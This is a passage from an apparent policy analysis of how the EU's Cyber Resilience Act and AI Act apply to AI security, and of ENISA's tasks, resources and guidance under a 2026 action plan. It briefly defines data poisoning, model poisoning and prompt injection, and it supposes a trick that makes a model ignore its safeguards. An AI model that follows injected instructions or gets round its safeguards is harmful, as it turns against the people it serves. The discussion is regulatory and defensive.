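The cloud cases depend on the CRA's definition of remote data processing. Software on a distant server counts as part of a product if the manufacturer designed it, or had it designed, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. If WardPlan used Kestrel through an API to predict when patients will go home, Kestrel would probably not be part of WardPlan, because Kestrel's developer made it for customers in general. WardPlan's maker would still have to consider in its risk assessment what happens if Kestrel fails or someone manipulates it.

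Downloadable models are harder to classify, partly because the CRA does not specify whether a file of model weights is software in its own right. Supplying a model for free can also count as commercial if the developer does it to attract customers to its paid services. The position is clearer for a European company that builds such a model into a product it sells, since the company is responsible for the whole product.

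### One assessment for two laws

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A high-risk system might control the pressure in a city's water pipes. Its provider must protect it against ordinary intrusions and, where appropriate, against attacks specific to AI. The article names data poisoning (tampering with the training data), model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components used in training) and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

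If the water system is also a product with digital elements, both laws apply to its security. Article 12 of the CRA prevents duplication by treating a product that meets the CRA's requirements for design and vulnerability handling as also meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act (reproduced in Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems*, 2024). The manufacturer must show in its CRA declaration of conformity that the product reaches the level of protection the AI Act requires. It must still address accuracy and robustness separately.

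The manufacturer normally follows the AI Act's assessment procedure for both laws. Products that the CRA lists as important or critical are an exception. If the AI Act would let the manufacturer assess such a product itself but the CRA requires a stricter procedure, the CRA's procedure applies to cybersecurity. Without this exception, a firewall maker could avoid an outside assessment by adding a high-risk AI function.

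Even with a single assessment, the CRA requires manufacturers to assess the risks of the particular product, which for an AI product include attacks on the model. An ordinary security check is therefore not enough. A tester who looks only for weak passwords and outdated libraries, for example, would miss poisoned training data.

The Commission is writing guidance on how the two laws fit together, including on assessments and incident reports. In June it was tentatively aiming to adopt this guidance by the end of 2026.

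### The gap until the high-risk rules apply

In the plan, the Commission says that poisoning, adversarial attacks and prompt injection "must also be carefully assessed and mitigated" under the relevant provisions of the AI Act. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that an AI system reads, such as an email, so that the system follows them. For most AI systems the relevant provision is Article 15, which the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed later in July 2026.

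The AI Act's high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in products already under EU safety law, such as lifts. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will generally be covered only if their design later changes significantly. A company that sells an AI controller to a water utility in early 2027 therefore has no duty under Article 15 to protect it against data poisoning, and may never have one.

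Other laws cover part of the gap. If its country has transposed NIS2, the utility must manage its own risks under the directive. It can also demand better security in its contract. If the controller runs on a model with systemic risk, Article 55 of the AI Act requires the model's provider to secure the model. Neither obligation directly binds the company that built the controller and knows most about its weaknesses.

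One advantage of the delay is that the high-risk rules and the CRA now start to apply nine days apart. On the original timetable, the high-risk rules would have applied more than 16 months before the CRA, so manufacturers could not have used the single assessment at first.

Even after December 2027, Article 15 of the AI Act will not cover many of the systems most exposed to prompt injection. An assistant that reads a hospital's email and can send files is an obvious target, but it is not high-risk merely because a hospital uses it. The Act's recitals also exclude components used solely for cybersecurity from the safety components of critical infrastructure, so Article 15 will not cover many of the AI defence tools that the Commission promotes in the plan either.

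The CRA will cover more of these tools because it applies to connected products whether or not they are high-risk. A manufacturer that sells the email assistant as a program will have to consider prompt injection in its risk assessment and fix weaknesses during the support period. That may be difficult because developers can make prompt injection harder but cannot reliably rule it out. The manufacturer may have to limit what the assistant can do, for example by requiring a person to approve each file before it leaves the hospital.

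## What the plan asks of ENISA

The European Commission gives ENISA eleven tasks in the plan, counting those outside the nine key actions. No other EU agency gets as many. All eleven consist of advice, coordination or shared services, because ENISA cannot inspect a company, give it orders or fine it.

### ENISA's mandate

The Cybersecurity Act, Regulation (EU) 2019/881, sets ENISA's basic mandate. The agency advises the EU institutions on policy, helps Member States apply EU cybersecurity law, organises training and exercises, and analyses threats and new technology. It also helps national response teams work together during attacks, but each country stays in charge of its own response.

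ENISA's certification work has similar limits. The agency drafts schemes under which companies can have products and services tested against common security requirements. The Commission then adopts each scheme, and national authorities supervise the certificates. ENISA can shape the requirements for a smart card, for example, but does not decide whether a particular card passes.

Later laws have added more tasks. Under NIS2, ENISA maintains the European vulnerability database and reports every two years on the state of cybersecurity in the EU. It runs the reporting platform under the CRA and the Cybersecurity Reserve under the Cyber Solidarity Act. That act also lets the Commission or the Member States' crisis network ask ENISA to review a major incident, if the countries concerned agree. After a large AI-powered attack, other operators could learn from such a review how the attackers got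 in. The Commission does not mention this option in the plan.

### The eleven tasks

The table lists the tasks and the part of ENISA's current mandate that best fits each one.

| Task | Date | Basis in current law |
|---|---|---|
| Help the Commission write the Blueprint | Q4 2026 | Policy advice |
| Develop the testing platform with the JRC | Q4 2026 | Capacity-building and analysis of new technology |
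| Issue guidance on AI-powered threats and the secure use of AI | From Q3 2026 | Advice and best practices |
| Explore how to help AI providers share threat intelligence | None | Support for information sharing |
| Adapt the vulnerability database and reporting platform to AI | From Q3 2026 | NIS2 and the CRA |
| Help Member States get patches installed faster | None | Support for Member States |
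| Map critical open source components and run the pilot campaign | Q4 2026 | Capacity-building and work on vulnerabilities |
| Build a catalogue of AI services for repairing open source software | None | Analysis of the cybersecurity market |
| Support the Grand Challenge | Q4 2026 | Advice on research |
| Join a working group on frontier AI in defence | None | Technical advice |
| Add AI to the European Cybersecurity Skills Framework | None | Training and education |

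The current mandate easily covers most of these tasks. Updating the skills framework is probably the easiest, since ENISA already maintains it. The framework describes typical cybersecurity jobs, such as incident responder, and the skills each requires. By the end of 2025, 18 Member States and 26 training organisations had endorsed it, according to ENISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026). Under the plan, ENISA is to add AI skills to the existing job profiles and define new roles where necessary.

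The catalogue of AI services fits less closely with the Cybersecurity Act, which lets ENISA analyse the cybersecurity market. A catalogue goes further because it also steers customers towards particular suppliers. If 40 companies apply and ENISA lists 15, the rejected companies will want to know why, and the others will probably advertise their listing as a seal of approval. ENISA therefore needs to publish its selection criteria before naming any suppliers. In 2025, ENISA began drafting a certification scheme for managed security services, which could eventually provide an objective test for some suppliers. The scheme would be less useful for software that maintainers run themselves.

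ENISA's role in the defence working group will have to stay narrow, because the Cybersecurity Act leaves defence and national security to the Member States. For instance, the agency can explain how a model might be manipulated, but has no say in whether an army uses that model.

Sharing threat intelligence with AI providers could be the most valuable of the undated tasks. A provider may notice that someone is using its model to prepare an attack before the victim sees anything unusual. ENISA already has a partnership programme for exchanging threat information, but it had only nine members at the end of 2025, including one that joined that year. Members answered 67% of the agency's requests for information. AI providers could join it or set up something similar, but ENISA cannot make them share anything. The Commission asks it only to "explore ways to assist" such cooperation.

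### Money and staff

The Commission assigns no money or posts to any of the eleven tasks. ENISA's *Statement of revenue and expenditure for the 2026 financial year* (2026) sets a budget of €27.2 million. Excluding money for externally funded projects, this is about €476,000 more than in 2025, and staff costs rose by almost the same amount. The budget for operational work fell slightly, to €6.9 million. The number of authorised posts stayed at 83.

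These posts do not include contract staff. With contract staff, ENISA had 127 employees at the end of 2025, plus 12 experts on loan from Member States. If each of the eleven tasks took two people full time, the tasks would occupy about one in six employees. ENISA would have to take those people off other work or hire new ones. In 2025, it took up to 200 days to choose a candidate after advertising a vacancy.

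The Commission can provide more money through contribution agreements, under which it pays ENISA to run a particular service. The Commission and ENISA signed agreements worth €28.1 million in 2025. The Commission finances the Cybersecurity Reserve this way and could do the same for the testing platform or the open source campaign. But this money is set aside for a specific purpose, so ENISA could not use it to fill general staffing gaps.

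Before the plan, the Berlin think tank interface had argued that the EU should either give ENISA resources to match its responsibilities or narrow its mandate considerably. ENISA's management board, on which the Member States and the Commission sit, urged the agency in its assessment of 2025 to intensify its work under the CRA, particularly on open source software. The plan adds to that work and removes none of ENISA's other tasks.

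### What ENISA has published since July

ENISA published its first guidance on 7 July 2026, the same day as the plan. The guidance can count towards Key Action 4, but the plan did not prompt it, because ENISA had started drafting in early May. In *ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era*, ENISA (2026) calls its recommendations an initial set and promises to align them with the Commission's plan.

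ENISA's main advice is to spend less effort on finding vulnerabilities and more on deciding which to fix first. One company told the agency that it had registered about 80 vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the first quarter of 2026. With frontier AI tools, the number rose to about 500 a day. No repair team can keep up with that by working through the list in order, so ENISA recommends existing scoring methods that estimate how likely attackers are to exploit each vulnerability.

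The guidance is less helpful on how to install fixes quickly. ENISA describes an "authority gap", in which committees take too long to approve changes to computer systems when an automated attack needs only minutes. Critical service providers may therefore have to let software install patches without waiting for approval. But ENISA also warns that automatic updates can break systems, and it wants people to stay in control of important decisions. It does not specify which systems are suitable for automatic patching, so providers will have to decide that themselves. A hospital, for example, could reasonably patch office laptops automatically but still require approval for the system that allocates beds.

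Some of ENISA's recommendations are out of reach for small organisations. For example, ENISA wants defenders to aim to detect and respond to attacks in under ten minutes, which a small water company with no security staff at night cannot do unless it pays someone else to watch its network. ENISA acknowledges that small firms need more guidance and access to the latest models, but most of its advice suits organisations with a security team. In the plan, the Commission asks that guidance under Key Action 4 take small firms' needs into account, so later versions should be more useful to them.

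ENISA recommends that national authorities scan critical infrastructure for weaknesses and require operators to confirm in annual audits that they meet basic zero-trust standards. Only the national authorities can impose this requirement, using their own powers.

In September, ENISA (2026) published its *Threat Landscape 2026*, which found that criminals, state-linked groups and disinformation networks had all continued to adopt AI. The report covers 2025 and so predates Claude Mythos Preview, which makes it more useful as a baseline than as evidence of what attackers can do with such a model. Attacks that flood a website with traffic until it fails, which do not require finding software flaws, made up 51.3% of recorded activity. Unauthorised access accounted for another 39.5%, and exploited vulnerabilities played a part in 60.4% of that. These last two figures are the most likely to rise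 if models like Mythos reach criminals.

The report that NIS2 requires every two years followed on 10 November. ENISA rated the threat level in the EU as "substantial", meaning serious disruption is a realistic possibility for important organisations. It also gave Member States an average score of 71.53 out of 100 for their cybersecurity maturity and resources, according to EconoTimes' *EU Cybersecurity Posture Improves, but Threat Level Remains Substantial* (2026). ENISA found that attackers use AI to write convincing phishing messages, produce fake audio and video, find vulnerabilities faster and develop malicious software, according to Kitson's *European cyber security watchdog* (2026). It is hard to say how common this is, because a well-written phishing email looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it. ENISA's five priorities include strict enforcement of existing law,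 which is also the Commission's approach in the plan.

ENISA published its *Threat Landscape 2025*, which the Commission cites in the plan, without noticing that AI had invented some of the links. The mistake is embarrassing for an agency that now advises others on using AI securely, but it also gives ENISA a good example of why people need to check a model's output. The agency adopted an internal AI policy in early 2026 and states that the 2026 edition contains no AI-generated content.

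The catalogue of AI services and the revised skills framework do not appear to have come out by early December.

### The division of labour with the AI Office

The AI Office judges whether providers have assessed and reduced the risks of their models. ENISA helps organisations use those models for their own security and defend themselves against people who misuse them. In its July guidance, ENISA describes the AI Office's enforcement powers but does not claim any of its own.

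The two bodies' work still overlaps when ENISA tests a model. Suppose ENISA's staff, while using Mythos 5 to look for vulnerabilities, discover that a simple trick makes the model ignore its safeguards. The AI Office would want to know, because the discovery is relevant to whether Anthropic has met its duties under Article 55. The AI Act does not require ENISA to report it, and ENISA, unlike the scientific panel, has no formal procedure for alerting the Commission. ENISA could still tell the AI Office informally, unless the terms of its access to the model forbade this.

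Incident reports can also go to different bodies. In the Kestrel example, the model's provider reports the September break-in to the AI Office, while the water company reports it to its national authority. NIS2 requires each country to send ENISA an anonymised summary of incidents every three months. ENISA hears sooner if the incident is serious and the national authority considers it appropriate, especially if it affects several countries. So by mid-September, the AI Office may know which model the criminals used and the national authority may know which company they attacked, while ENISA may know neither. If the AI Office sent ENISA a short warning, ENISA could tell other water companies within days what to look for.

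No article of the AI Act requires the AI Office to send such a warning. The Act does give ENISA a permanent seat on the advisory forum that provides technical expertise to the Commission, and recital 78 encourages the Commission to cooperate with ENISA on the security of AI systems. A high-risk AI system certified under a scheme that ENISA drafts can also be presumed to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements. None of these provisions gives ENISA a right to see incident reports or providers' Model Reports.

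Article 7 of the Cybersecurity Act requires ENISA to cooperate with the EU institutions on matters of common concern, and allows practical arrangements for specific tasks. Since the AI Office is part of the Commission, it could agree with ENISA, without a new law, on what information to share, how quickly, and how to protect trade secrets. The plan does not propose such an arrangement, although it calls for "structured information sharing" on AI-driven threats through existing EU networks.

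The EU's record on information-sharing suggests that a written agreement would be worthwhile. In September, the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending, criticised gaps in information-sharing that hinder the response to major cyber incidents (Muncaster, 2026, *EU Auditors Warn Information-Sharing Gaps Are Hindering Cyber Incident*). ENISA's director, Juhan Lepassaar, called for timely information-sharing when he presented the November report.

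### The proposed new Cybersecurity Act

On 20 January 2026, almost six months before the plan, the European Commission proposed to replace the Cybersecurity Act. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would give ENISA a new mandate, revise the certification rules and address the security of technology supply chains.

ENISA would issue early alerts about cyber threats and help companies respond to ransomware, according to the European Outdoor Group, a trade body for the outdoor industry. According to the legislative tracker BILL, certification would also extend to an organisation's overall security, and approved providers could issue European attestations of cybersecurity skills. The Commission also wants ENISA to offer better services for managing vulnerabilities, which would support the same work as Key Action 5.

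ENISA's budget would grow by 81.5% compared with 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2*. If the 2025 baseline is the roughly €26.7 million ENISA received without project money, the agency would have about €48.5 million a year. Staff account for 59% of its 2026 budget, so much of the increase would probably pay for more people. ENISA would also charge fees for some services, such as testing tools and the upkeep of certification schemes. These fees are expected to benefit the EU budget by about €18.5 million from 2028 to 2034, or €2.6 million a year, so they would cover only a small part of the agency's costs.

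Parliament and the Council do not appear to have agreed on the proposal by early December 2026. Besides ENISA's new mandate, the proposal contains much more sensitive measures. It would let the EU restrict suppliers it considers high-risk, and mobile operators would have 36 months to remove those suppliers' components from key parts of their networks. A dispute over the cost of replacing this equipment could delay ENISA's mandate, even if nobody objects to the mandate itself.

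ENISA can carry out all eleven tasks under current law, though some only if that law is read generously, so the action plan does not depend on the new powers. For example, ENISA can already publish warnings about AI-powered attacks without a formal system of early alerts. The plan mentions neither the Cybersecurity Act nor its proposed replacement, but the replacement would give some of this work a firmer legal basis.

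The plan's timetable is harder to reconcile with ENISA's resources. The proposed increase is part of the next EU budget, which starts in 2028, but all six tasks with dates start or fall due by the end of 2026. For at least a year, ENISA will have to do this work with roughly its present staff, unless the Commission pays for some of it through contribution agreements.
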